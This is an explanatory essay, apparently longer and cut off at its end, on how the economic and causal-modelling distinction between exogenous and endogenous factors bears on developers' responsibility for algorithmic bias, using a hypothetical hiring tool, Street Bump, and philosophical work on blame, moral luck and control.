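# Exogenous and endogenous factors in responsibility for algorithmic harm

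## What do "exogenous" and "endogenous" mean when an algorithm causes harm?

A factor is exogenous if a given model or inquiry takes it as fixed from outside and does not explain it. It is endogenous if the model itself determines its value. Economists use the two words for the variables in their equations. When an algorithm harms someone, for instance when a lending program turns down good borrowers from one ethnic group, we can use the same words to ask how much of the harm came from the developer and how much from the world around it. The developer is the person or organisation that designs, trains or substantially modifies the system. The world around it includes the data, the society that produced the data, and the deployer, meaning the bank, hospital or employer that puts the system to use.

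*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical case that shows how a dispute over the terms "exogenous" and "endogenous" can start. An engineer has records of job candidates, each rated by a human assessor, and builds a program to predict how suitable new candidates are. It picks far fewer women than men. A colleague has just improved a smile detector that failed on women by adding more photographs of them, so he collects many more records of female candidates. This changes nothing, because the program has learned to predict the assessors' ratings, which are a poor measure of actual ability.

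The engineer wrote none of the ratings, so he can blame the data, but he did choose the ratings as the thing to predict, so a critic can blame him. People have the same dispute about real systems. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts a public one from June 2020 between Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. It followed an incident in which a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. LeCun said that "ML systems are biased when data is biased".

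### The economist's distinction

In economics, a variable is endogenous if the model solves for it and exogenous if the economist feeds it into the model. The interest rate can be either, depending on the model. The IS model (for "investment" and "saving") describes the market for goods. Firms borrow to invest, so a higher interest rate reduces investment and output. The economist feeds in an interest rate and solves for output, so the interest rate is exogenous and output is endogenous. The LM model (for "liquidity" and "money") describes the market for money. People want to hold more money when their incomes rise and less when the interest rate rises. Here the economist feeds in the money supply and income, which equals output for a whole economy, and solves for the interest rate, which is now endogenous.

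A simple version of the two models, with prices held fixed, is

$$Y = A - br \quad \text{(goods)}, \qquad M = kY - hr \quad \text{(money)},$$

where $Y$ is output, $r$ is the interest rate, $A$ is the part of spending that does not depend on the interest rate, $M$ is the money supply, and $b$, $k$ and $h$ are positive constants. The goods equation alone yields $Y$ for any $r$ one cares to supply. The money equation alone yields $r$ for any $Y$. Solving them together gives

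$$r = \frac{kA - M}{h + kb}.$$

Output no longer appears on the right-hand side. In the combined IS-LM model, output and the interest rate are both endogenous, while $M$ and $A$ are still exogenous. A larger model, with a central bank that adjusts the money supply in response to inflation, would make $M$ endogenous too.

Nothing about lenders or borrowers changes between these models. "Exogenous" describes a variable's place in a model, and it doesn't mean "uncaused": the interest rate in the IS model has causes, which the IS model leaves out. (Econometricians also call an explanatory variable endogenous when it correlates with the error term of a regression. That is a technical condition on statistical estimates, and the argument about algorithmic harm does not turn on it.)

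### The same line in causal models

People who study causation formally draw a parallel distinction in structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how some variables depend on others. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls a variable exogenous when factors outside the model determine its value, and endogenous when the exogenous variables ultimately determine it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the same definition.

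Halpern's example is a forest fire. Lightning may strike ($L = 1$) or not ($L = 0$), an arsonist may drop a match ($MD = 1$) or not, and the forest may burn ($FF = 1$) or not. Everything else goes into a background variable $U$ with three parts. $U_1$ covers the weather that produces lightning, and $U_2$ covers whatever leads the arsonist to drop the match. $U_3$ is 1 if one source of fire is enough and 2 if the wood is so wet that it takes both. The equations for lightning and the match are $L = U_1$ and $MD = U_2$. In the equation for the fire, $FF$ is the larger of $L$ and $MD$ when one source is enough, and the smaller when it takes both.

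Once the values of $U$ are set, the equations determine all the other variables. We can also use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise. For example, to find out whether the forest would have burned without the arsonist, we replace $MD = U_2$ with $MD = 0$ and solve again. If lightning struck and one source of fire was enough, the forest still burns.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) points out that only endogenous variables can be causes in this framework. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that an exogenous factor caused the harm. If the engineer with the hiring program treats the assessors' ratings as background, he cannot identify them as a cause. To blame the ratings, he has to include them in his model as endogenous variables.

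### Outside the model and outside the developer's control

The engineer probably uses "outside" to mean that he could not have changed the ratings. This is a second meaning of "exogenous", and arguments about responsibility tend to shift to it from the first. The technical literature makes this shift easy. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* says that when a modeller treats the dryness of the wood as exogenous, its value is taken as given and "out of the control of the modeler". But the modeller is whoever writes the equations. That may be a statistician or a court's expert witness, and need not be the person whose conduct is in question.

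Halpern's forest fire example shows that being outside a model is different from being outside anyone's control. Whatever leads the arsonist to drop the match is in $U_2$, outside the model, but that doesn't mean the arsonist had no control over the match. Lightning is endogenous because it has its own equation, yet no one controls it.

The same is true of the hiring program. Suppose a statistician compares several versions of the program to learn how the mix of candidates affects its errors, and every version predicts the assessors' ratings. Her study treats the label choice, meaning the developer's choice of the measured quantity that a model is trained to predict, as a fixed background condition and does not explain it. The engineer still made that choice, and might have trained the program to predict something else, such as performance after a year in the job. Calling a factor exogenous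 in the statistician's sense therefore gives no reason to think that the developer had no control over it. Showing that would take separate evidence about what the developer could have done, and whether lack of control excuses anyone is a further moral question.

### Who acts at each stage

That kind of evidence has to come from how people build learned systems, which are programs that extract a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Several people work on such a system in turn.

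First, someone decides what to predict and why, usually a deployer with a decision to make or a developer with a product in mind. This choice can introduce problems before there is any data. Stinson gives the example of a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang that set out to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. In Stinson's view, the choice of problem was already skewed towards the perspective of the police, because the histories of eugenics and criminal justice both gave reason to expect that any correlation between faces and "criminality" would reflect who gets convicted.

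The next stage, data collection, involves picking a population and deciding what to measure about it, but Suresh and Guttag note that practitioners often take an existing dataset instead. Their example is ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images. About 45 per cent of the images come from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India, and a program trained on them does worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India. A developer who downloads ImageNet had no say in which photographs went into it, but is still the one who decides to rely on it for users in Pakistan.

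The developer chooses the label, even when other people produced the records. Police officers make arrests and doctors write prescriptions, but the developer decides to use "arrested" to stand for "committed a crime", or "received pain medication" for "was in pain" (both examples are from Suresh and Guttag).

Training is the most plainly internal stage, since the developer picks the type of model, its settings and the quantity it optimises. Training can cause harm even when the data are sound. When the pandemic cancelled Britain's school-leaving exams in 2020, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given, and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost marks on average while pupils at fee-paying schools gained. Stinson finds no bias in the training data, which included every school's past results. The problem was that the model tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's record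 that no pupil could receive an A*, the top grade, at a school that had never produced one.

In testing, the developer decides which people the system must work for and what counts as working. The test data may again be a public benchmark that someone else assembled. A system can score well on average and still fail for a particular group. Stinson mentions blood-oxygen monitors that manufacturers calibrated for lighter skin and that often miss clinically important oxygen levels in patients with dark skin.

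The deployer and the users are mainly responsible for deployment. The people the system is used on may differ from those in the training data, or a judge may read a risk score in a way that its designers did not expect. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, adds that harm often starts when a tool built to assist people begins making decisions on its own. A rule can also be harmless until somebody uses it for the wrong job. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020, then fell behind in hiring teachers. Although the list of names was accurate, pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for school to start.

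### Five senses of "responsible"

Knowing at what stage bias entered does not settle who is responsible for it. Stinson treats these as separate questions, since the bias may lie in a dataset even though the people who gathered it did nothing irresponsible, and well-meaning programmers may build a biased model. "Responsible" also has several meanings, and the defense that a cause was external affects each of them differently.

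Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one was at fault. Blameworthiness means deserving blame because of one's own faulty conduct. In one of Halpern's examples, a doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies of it. The doctor caused the death, but if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, he is perhaps not to blame, although a court may care more about what he should have known. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. One man causes the death, but Halpern assigns each of the ten a degree of blame of 1/10, based on how much each should have expected to contribute, given what he knew. This measure doesn't address whether it was wrong to shoot, so it is only one part of blameworthiness in the ordinary sense.

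In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA), the philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the usual two conditions for holding someone responsible in this blaming sense. The person must have controlled the actions that caused the outcome (the control condition) and been in a position to know what they were doing. The defence that the cause was external is strongest against this kind of responsibility.

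It is weaker against accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to others who may judge or sanction it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, analyses accountability as a relation in which someone owes an account to someone else, for some state of affairs, by some standard. Much confusion comes from not specifying to whom the account is owed. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a software vendor may satisfy the bank that bought its lending program but tell rejected applicants nothing.

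Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. One prominent view is that this is impossible. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on accountability in computing dates from the 1990s, holds that it is possible, for example when the harm comes from the person's subordinate, pet or technological artefact. If Nissenbaum is right, the engineer owes the rejected women an explanation even if the assessors' prejudice excuses him from blame.

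Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and it does not always require fault. Nissenbaum argued that software developers should be strictly liable for their products, as makers of hazardous materials can be, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong.

The last sense is forward-looking and concerns repair. Goetze starts from parents, whom we expect to apologise for a child's misbehaviour and put things right although they did not control the child. Goetze argues that developers and deployers are similarly "entangled" with their systems through their professional roles. They should explain the system's decisions, replace the system if nobody can explain it, apologise to the people it wronged and fix the errors. Goetze grants that the theory needs more detail. It relies heavily on the comparison with parents, which fits a firm that sells and maintains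 a system better than a programmer who spent three months on it under contract. Still, the duty to repair does not depend on having been in control, so a developer who shows that the bias came from elsewhere must still answer the demand to fix it.

### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

"Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), by Batya Friedman and Nissenbaum, is the best-known attempt to sort bias by its origin. It divides unfair discrimination by computers into three kinds, which Stinson summarises. Pre-existing bias exists in society or in individuals independently of the system, and usually before it. Technical bias comes from the design and its limits, such as a screen too small to show every option, a misused random-number generator, or a crude formal definition of a complicated idea. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished,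 for example when written instructions reach users who cannot read.

The distinction between pre-existing and technical bias corresponds poorly to the one between exogenous and endogenous factors, because Friedman and Nissenbaum count the prejudices of a system's own designers as pre-existing, and a company has considerable influence over whom it hires and how it checks their work. The three kinds of bias can also overlap, as a road-repair app from Boston shows.

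Boston's Street Bump app used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record jolts as residents drove, so the city could find potholes without anyone reporting them. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page, the city built a first version in 2011 and the working version in 2012 with its public works department and outside firms. *Street Bumps, Big Data, and Educational Inequality* (Reich, 2013) reports a talk in which Kate Crawford, then a visiting professor at MIT, used the app as an example of how big data could magnify inequality. Wealthier districts have more smartphones, so the app would record more bumps there and those districts could get more repairs.

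Stinson finds it hard to say which kind of bias this is. It could be pre-existing, because phones are unequally distributed in society at large, technical, because the app depends on hardware that only certain phones contain, or emergent, because the designers expected users with different means from those the city had. Each label also points towards a different party (society, the designers, the users), so choosing a label partly decides who should answer for the result.

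It is uncertain whether the harm happened. Rampton (2014) reported for Reuters that John Podesta, then leading a White House review of big data, told a workshop in April 2014 that Street Bump had inadvertently directed repair crews to wealthier neighbourhoods and that the city later fixed the app. The review, published days later as *Big Data* (White House, 2014), says instead that the team saw before the launch that poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry smartphones or download the app. The team therefore gave the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover all districts equally, and used the public's data as a supplement. The review's information came from the project's former manager, who had an interest in telling it that way. But a Boston Globe article of December 2012 had already described a test by 25 municipal employees, which fits the review's version better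 than Podesta's. The economist Thomas Lenard, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Takeaways from the White House Big Data Reports*, calls the case almost a non-example of discrimination.

If the review is right, the app illustrates the two meanings of "exogenous" better than it illustrates discrimination. The spread of smartphones across Boston was outside both the team's model and its control. But the team could choose whether to depend on that spread, and it sent the inspectors out first.

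## Why does the line between inside and outside depend on the question asked?

If Street Bump had sent repair crews to the wrong streets, people could have traced the error either to the spread of smartphones or to the team's reliance on them. A hypothetical hiring tool helps show how both answers can be right.

The tool adds each applicant's skill score to their number of internships and passes anyone whose total is at least 9. Anna and Ben both have a skill score of 7. Anna has done three internships, so her total is 10 and she passes. Ben comes from a region where few firms offer internships. He has done one, so his total is 8 and he fails.

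A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have occurred. Ben's lack of internships is one, because with a second internship he would have scored 9 and passed. The formula is another. If the developer had scored applicants as 1.5 times skill, Anna and Ben would both have scored 10.5. Other changes have other effects:

| Change | Anna's score | Ben's score | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
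| None | 10 | 8 | Anna |
| Ben does a second internship | 10 | 9 | Both |
| Anna does only one internship | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Formula becomes 1.5 × skill | 10.5 | 10.5 | Both |
| Formula becomes skill alone | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| Pass mark falls to 8 | 10 | 8 | Both |

We can write the score as $S + wN$, where $S$ is skill, $N$ is the number of internships and $w$ is the weight the developer gives to each internship, here 1. Anna's lead over Ben is then

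$$w\,(N_{\text{Anna}} - N_{\text{Ben}}) = 1 \times (3 - 1) = 2.$$

Anna's two-point lead over Ben is the weight on internships multiplied by the difference in how many they have done, so it disappears if either is zero. Because the lead requires both the formula and the inequality, it is hard to say what share of the two points belongs to each. The same combination can affect whole regions. If everyone in Anna's region has done three internships and everyone in Ben's has done one, Anna's neighbours need a skill of 6 to pass and Ben's need 8.

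### Five questions about one rejection

Suppose the employer asks a statistician what explains Anna's lead, given the formula. The statistician answers that the internships account for both points. She can't cite the formula, because the question holds it fixed. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* points out that a model's equations can also contain background assumptions. For example, an equation for a forest fire can assume that there is enough oxygen. Similarly, a statistician who writes "skill plus internships" has built a weight of 1 into her equation. She would have to replace that weight with a variable before she could find that it made any difference.

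If the employer asks what the developer could have changed, "inside" means within the developer's control, so the line falls in a different place. The developer could have given internships less weight, counted paid work as experience, or tested the tool on applicants from several regions, but it could not have given Ben a second internship. What the developer controls also depends on who it is. A large employer that builds its own tool may also run an internship scheme and decide where to offer places, while an outside vendor may have no say over the pass mark.

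Fault is a different matter, since people are not to blame for everything they could have changed. Even with the same formula, internship counts and scores, fault can depend on who knew about the regional shortage and who should have known. If the vendor saw figures on internships by region and sold the tool anyway, the vendor seems to be at fault. The employer seems to be at fault if it told the vendor that all its applicants came from one city and then used the tool nationwide.

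Whoever is best placed to prevent a repeat may have done nothing wrong. A vendor with 200 customers can fix the formula for all of them with one update, even if it based the design on false information. If the vendor has gone out of business, the employer can interview everyone who scores 8. A professional body that had no part in Ben's rejection could publish a better way to count experience.

None of this would end the underlying inequality. Ben passes under the formula of 1.5 times skill, but his region has no more internships than before, and he may lose the next job to someone with more experience. To learn what would change that, we have to explain the internship counts, for instance by looking at where firms open offices and who can afford to work for little pay. The counts, which the statistician took as given, are now endogenous, and the hiring formula hardly matters. Whether the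 developer owes Ben's region anything is a further moral question.

### What moves the line

People often disagree because they put the boundary of the model in different places. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) discuss a fielder who catches a ball before it can reach a solid wall with a window behind it. If we take the wall for granted, the catch didn't save the window, because the window was safe whatever the fielder did. If we make the wall a variable and are willing to imagine it missing, the catch did save the window. The two analyses differ only in what the modeller is prepared to vary.

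The answer also depends on the alternative we use for comparison. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6, but one day gets home at 6:10 because of bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 might also have got him home on time, but people blame the traffic because it was unusual.

People can disagree about what is normal in Ben's case. If three internships are normal, his single internship looks like the cause. If most hiring tools ignore internships, the formula looks like the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "normal" can refer to statistics or to moral obligations, among other things, and these can conflict when an unfair practice is common. The explanation also depends on whether we are asking why Ben was rejected or why he and Anna were treated differently. An employer could treat them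 alike by dropping internships from the formula and leaving the pass mark at 9, but then both would fail.

The line also depends on the period considered. On the day Ben applies, his internships and the formula are both fixed, and only a recruiter who overrules the tool can still change the result. During the months of design, the formula can still change, and over ten years the supply of internships can too. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) includes time among the boundaries that anyone setting up an optimisation problem has to choose. In one of its examples, a company assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler. This may shorten the queue, but people lose their chance to chat and eventually work together less well, which a one-week study would not show.

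The purpose of asking usually settles the other choices. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer attributes it to bad road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable, and the experts could agree on all the facts. Each has picked a factor that people in their field study and might be able to address.

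### Where the bias is and who is responsible

Stinson finds that the usual way of sorting algorithmic bias into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms similarly mixes two questions. Data and algorithms are places in a system where bias can occur, but people are candidates for responsibility. Stinson therefore treats location and responsibility as "orthogonal" axes, meaning that they are independent of each other.

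For the responsibility axis, Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Stinson calls Wu and Zhang's attempt to read "criminality" from faces negligent, because there was plenty of published evidence to warn them. The Toronto school boards that sorted pupils by surname are a grey area, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen the delay. Face-recognition datasets contain few Black women partly because computer science departments lack diversity, so the gap is not an accident, but it may not be any individual researcher's fault either.

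Knowing where a harm originates does not always show how to remedy it. In Toronto the unevenness was in the pupils' surnames, and Stinson observes that fixing the dataset would have meant making people change their names. Ben's record is also accurate, and "correcting" it would mean inventing an internship.

Bias can also arise with artificial data that reflect nothing about any society. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues on *k*-means, a standard method that sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by keeping each point close to its cluster's centre. Suppose the data contain a large, scattered group and a small group some distance away. When set to form two clusters, the method puts both centres in the large group and in effect treats the small group as outliers. A simple change to the quantity it minimises gives each group its own centre. The bias is in the algorithm,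 but whether anyone is to blame for using the standard version depends on what they used it for and what they knew.

"Orthogonal" is somewhat too strong if it suggests that where a problem lies is no evidence of who is responsible for it. For example, if the problem lies in the weight given to internships, we know to question whoever set that weight. Stinson concedes that the axes are hard to separate in messy real cases.

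### How a formal problem draws the line

The equations of a system do not show who was at fault. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, imagine a shirt company that chooses its textile supplier by minimising cost, and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The optimisation problem looks the same whether its designer carelessly left out the conditions, not knowing about them, or knew and left them out deliberately.

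An optimisation problem has three parts. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, the decision variables are the quantities the decision-maker can adjust, and the constraints are conditions that every solution must meet. Laufer and colleagues argue that each part involves value judgements that are easy to overlook. By choosing the decision variables, the modeller settles which factors count as within the decision-maker's control and treats the rest as exogenous. For example, a modeller might treat setting a regulatory fine as choosing a dollar amount, which leaves out the officials and the deliberation that produce real fines. Solving the problem then gives an amount without raising the question of who should decide it.

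Constraints can make a choice look like a necessity. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool lets a computer pick the weight $w$ that best matches past hiring decisions, but does not allow $w$ to exceed 1. Ben passes only if $7 + w \geq 9$, so he needs a weight of at least 2. The developer can truthfully say that every available weight would have failed him, but only because the developer capped the weight at 1. Laufer and colleagues make the general point that, with a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective, one can present any decision as optimal.

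They also describe "faulty modularity", in which people split one joint decision into separate problems and treat the answer to one as fixed when solving the next. Their example is a transport authority that decides how many motorway lanes to reserve for carpools, and then decides what toll to charge. The toll affects how many people drive, and the number of reserved lanes affects how many share a car, so the best choice for each depends on the other.

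The hiring tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the employer sets the pass mark $t$ and the vendor sets the weight $w$. Ben passes if $7 + w \geq t$. The employer could have passed him by lowering $t$ to 8, and the vendor by raising $w$ to 2. If each treats the other's number as given, each can attribute Ben's rejection to an exogenous factor. Both descriptions are accurate, but together they make the rejection seem outside everyone's control, although either party could have prevented it.

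### The framing trap

A developer who draws the boundary too narrowly can fix the formula and still leave Ben without a job. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term "framing trap" for a failure to model the whole system to which a standard such as fairness applies. They distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, developers take the data and labels as given and check how well the program predicts the labels, so fairness cannot be defined. In the data frame, researchers also question the inputs and outputs, for instance by asking whether the labels are biased. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

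The main example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, which judges may consult when they decide on release before trial. The developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if courts use certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the judge's decision is what matters to defendants. If judges follow the program only some of the time, the guarantee may fail, and if they depart from the program more often for one group than another, the guarantee may be worthless.

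In the hiring case, suppose the developer switches to 1.5 times skill, so that Anna and Ben both pass. The tool now treats them equally, but a recruiter has to choose between them and hires Anna because she has more internships, so Ben still has no job.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) warns that technical researchers risk the framing trap whenever they draw a "bounding box" around the system they study. Taken literally, this warning applies to every study, since nobody can model everything. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that including every person and thing that interacts with a tool would defeat the purpose of abstraction. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and stating clearly which parts of the system a claim of fairness covers. On this view, a narrow boundary is acceptable if no claims extend beyond it.

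The customer may also set the boundary. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) studied the Dutch public employment service UWV's procurement documents for a system to match job seekers with vacancies by skill. The documents strongly emphasized privacy and security but set no standard for match quality and did not mention non-discrimination law. A supplier could therefore meet the specification without checking whether the system worked worse for some groups.

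UWV may have relied on its general legal duties. The study found omissions but could not observe any harm, because nobody had yet built the system. Still, a supplier who later said that discrimination testing was outside its brief would be correct. That would not settle whether the supplier should have raised the matter or whether UWV should have written a better brief.

### Is the line arbitrary?

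If the line between inside and outside moves with the question, developers and their critics can each choose a question that gives the answer they want about the developer's responsibility. Halpern and Hitchcock's work gives a partial reason to keep the distinction anyway. They accept that the choice of variables is subjective, which makes judgements about causation partly subjective. But once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of changing them. Ben would have scored 9 with a second internship, regardless of who asks or why. If a vendor and a critic both treat the weight as a variable but disagree about what a weight of 2 would have done, they cannot both be right.

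Some choices of variables are also easier to defend than others. *Causes and Explanations* considers a plant that dies because Billy broke his promise to water it. The plant would also have lived if Vladimir Putin had watered it, but a modeller can leave out that possibility as too ridiculous. It would be harder to leave out the owner's sister, who has a key and came by to check on things. By this standard, a vendor may ignore the possibility of finding Ben an internship but cannot reasonably ignore the possibility of a different weight, because choosing weights is its job.

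Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest testing a model's stability by adding variables one at a time and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict keeps switching, a lawyer can fairly attack an opponent who stopped adding variables at a convenient point. If it settles, we have a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. A model of Ben's case that omits the recruiter might fail this test, for example if the recruiter often overrules the tool.

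This reply works well for questions about scores and about which formulas the developer could have used, although evidence about the formulas may be harder to get. It works less well for questions about fault, which also need a standard of conduct. Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a vendor ought to check for regional differences.

Values can influence even causal judgements. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected what they identified as a cause. *Causes and Explanations* states that it has no general theory of which variables to include. The most we can say against the charge of arbitrariness is that people who state their question can be held to the answer, and that others can give reasons against their choice of question.

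### Carrying an answer over to another question

A true answer to one question can mislead when someone uses it to answer another. The statistician was right that internships account for Anna's whole lead. But the vendor commits a fallacy if it cites this finding to show that its formula did no harm, because the statistician held the formula fixed and so could not have found anything wrong with it.

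LeCun's comment on the blurred picture of Obama invites the same mistake. Stinson quotes the rest of it, where LeCun says that the exact same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on a dataset from Senegal. He may well be right about what would happen if we changed the data and kept the system. But a comparison that keeps the system fixed cannot show whether a different design would have done better with the same photographs. It is also irrelevant to whether the developers should have tested the tool on a wider range of faces.

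Critics of developers can make the same mistake in the other direction. The developer could have passed Ben by changing one number, but that doesn't show that it was at fault, much less that it caused the shortage of internships in his region. Being able to prevent a repeat doesn't imply blame either. A vendor that updates its formula after an employer misled it is fixing a problem the employer caused, and if we treated every such fix as an admission of fault, vendors would have a reason to delay them.

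We can sometimes infer one answer from another, but only with extra premises. To conclude from "the developer could have changed the formula" that "the developer was at fault", we have to add that the developer should have foreseen the effect on applicants like Ben and that it owed them that much care. The vendor can dispute either premise and still accept all the scores.

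## When does lack of control excuse a developer?

The vendor of the hiring tool could have passed Ben by changing one number. It may still deny blame, on the ground that it did not control the shortage of internships in his region. We can set out this excuse as an argument:

1. People are blameworthy only for what they control.
2. The developer did not control the factor that caused the harm.
3. Therefore the developer is not blameworthy for the harm.

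The argument is valid only if blame for a harm requires control over every factor that contributed to it, which is too strict. An arsonist is to blame for a fire even though he doesn't control the dryness of the wood or the oxygen in the air. Blame far more plausibly requires control over one's own conduct. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer with no control over its data still decides what to do with them.

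### Moral luck

Some form of the control condition is worth keeping because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control, and those people often have little power. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent, but object that she alone was held liable when upstream failures, such as poor risk controls in the vehicle, had contributed. They also think it unfeasible to expect anyone to take over a self-driving vehicle safely in under ten seconds.

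The University of Notre Dame's *Moral Luck*, a set of notes on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, states a stricter version of the condition, under which we should not judge two people differently if their actions differ only because of factors outside their control. Nagel and Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that we don't judge people this way. In one of Nagel's cases, a driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he will have only a minor lapse to regret. He has no control over whether a child appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone even though a significant part of what we judge depends on factors beyond that person's control.

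Developers can have moral luck too. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a program that detects skin cancer from images. Suppose two developers each train such a program on an archive with few pictures of dark skin, and neither tests it on dark skin. One happens to sell to a hospital where nearly all the patients have pale skin, and nothing goes wrong. The other's program misses cancers in dozens of patients. Most of us would blame the second developer more.

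People who reject moral luck would say the two developers are equally to blame and the missed cancers only revealed one developer's carelessness, while people who accept it would say the second is more to blame. Since both sides blame the second developer for skipping the test, neither view supports its excuse. To be excused, a developer would have to be more like Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Whether a developer is in that position depends on what it controlled.

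### What did the developer control?

The developer of the skin-cancer program probably had no control over the existence of the gap in the archive. It did not decide which patients saw a dermatologist over the past thirty years, or whose skin the doctors photographed. (A hospital group that builds its own program from its own records might have decided some of this.)

The developer could, however, choose whether to rely on the archive. It could have looked for a second archive, paid for new photographs, or offered the program only for patients like those in its data. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf describe a real case of reliance on outside material in *When AI Moves Downstream*. In 2023 some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed this in a post to a bug in an open-source library. Grodzinsky and colleagues read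 the post as expressing regret while placing responsibility on the people who wrote the library. That reading may be a little unfair, since Altman could name a cause without denying responsibility and his post also announced a fix, but OpenAI did choose to use the library.

A developer may also be able to predict and reduce the effects of a factor that it can't remove. For example, it could test the skin-cancer program separately on light and dark skin, and tell hospitals if the results differ. Knowledge therefore matters as well as control, and Porter and colleagues ask whether people could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. To be held to account for it, people must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard reasonably expected of them.

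Finally, the developer nearly always controls whether to release the system, and so has to justify releasing it. Not having chosen the data is a weak justification for releasing a program known to work badly on some patients. The release may still be justified, because if some patients would otherwise get no diagnosis at all, keeping an imperfect program off the market can also lead to deaths.

### Blame for an earlier choice

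Sometimes a developer has no control when the harm occurs, for example because the program is running in a distant hospital. We can often still trace blame back to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly but who chose to drink knowing that he would drive home. Porter and colleagues report a similar view that, when AI systems behave in unforeseen ways, responsibility traces back to the people and institutions that voluntarily took on the risk of deploying them.

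The earlier choice may have taken control away from somebody else. In *Designing for Responsibility*, Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022) discuss officials who use systems that appear to them as black boxes. Such an official can't justify overruling the system because they depend on it for the knowledge needed to contest its output. Sattlegger and colleagues therefore hold that designers have a duty to build systems that leave users able to meet their own obligations. If the designers neglect this duty, the official's lack of control may excuse the official, but it counts against the designers.

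Designers can also build in this kind of traceability beforehand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to human moral reasons, and "tracing" requires a chain of control that keeps people responsible.

We can trace blame back to an earlier choice only if that choice was itself blameworthy. To judge this, we can use the distinction between recklessness and negligence that Stinson borrows from Heather Douglas. A developer is reckless if it knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, for example by releasing a program without a warning after its own tests show that the program misses a third of cancers on dark skin. It is negligent if it never ran those tests but should have known that they were needed. If it ran every test that anyone could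 reasonably expect, and the program then failed because of a fault in a new type of camera that nobody had reason to suspect, the developer is neither reckless nor negligent, and its excuse succeeds.

Negligence is the hardest of these for the control condition, since people seem to have no direct control over a risk they haven't noticed. But the negligent developer could have noticed the risk by running a test, and it controlled whether to run that test. If nobody in the field yet had reason to think of such a test, there is no earlier fault to trace the blame to.

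It is less clear how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm, but it seems enough to have foreseen, or to have been in a position to foresee, the kind of harm and roughly how likely it was. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting a pedestrian even though he didn't know which one he would hit. Likewise, a developer can be to blame for a misdiagnosis even though it couldn't have known which patient its program would misdiagnose.

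### Can a learning system leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that some machines leave nobody with enough control to be responsible. We traditionally hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this practice assigns responsibility to whoever has control, which the manufacturer hands to the operator by specifying what the machine will do.

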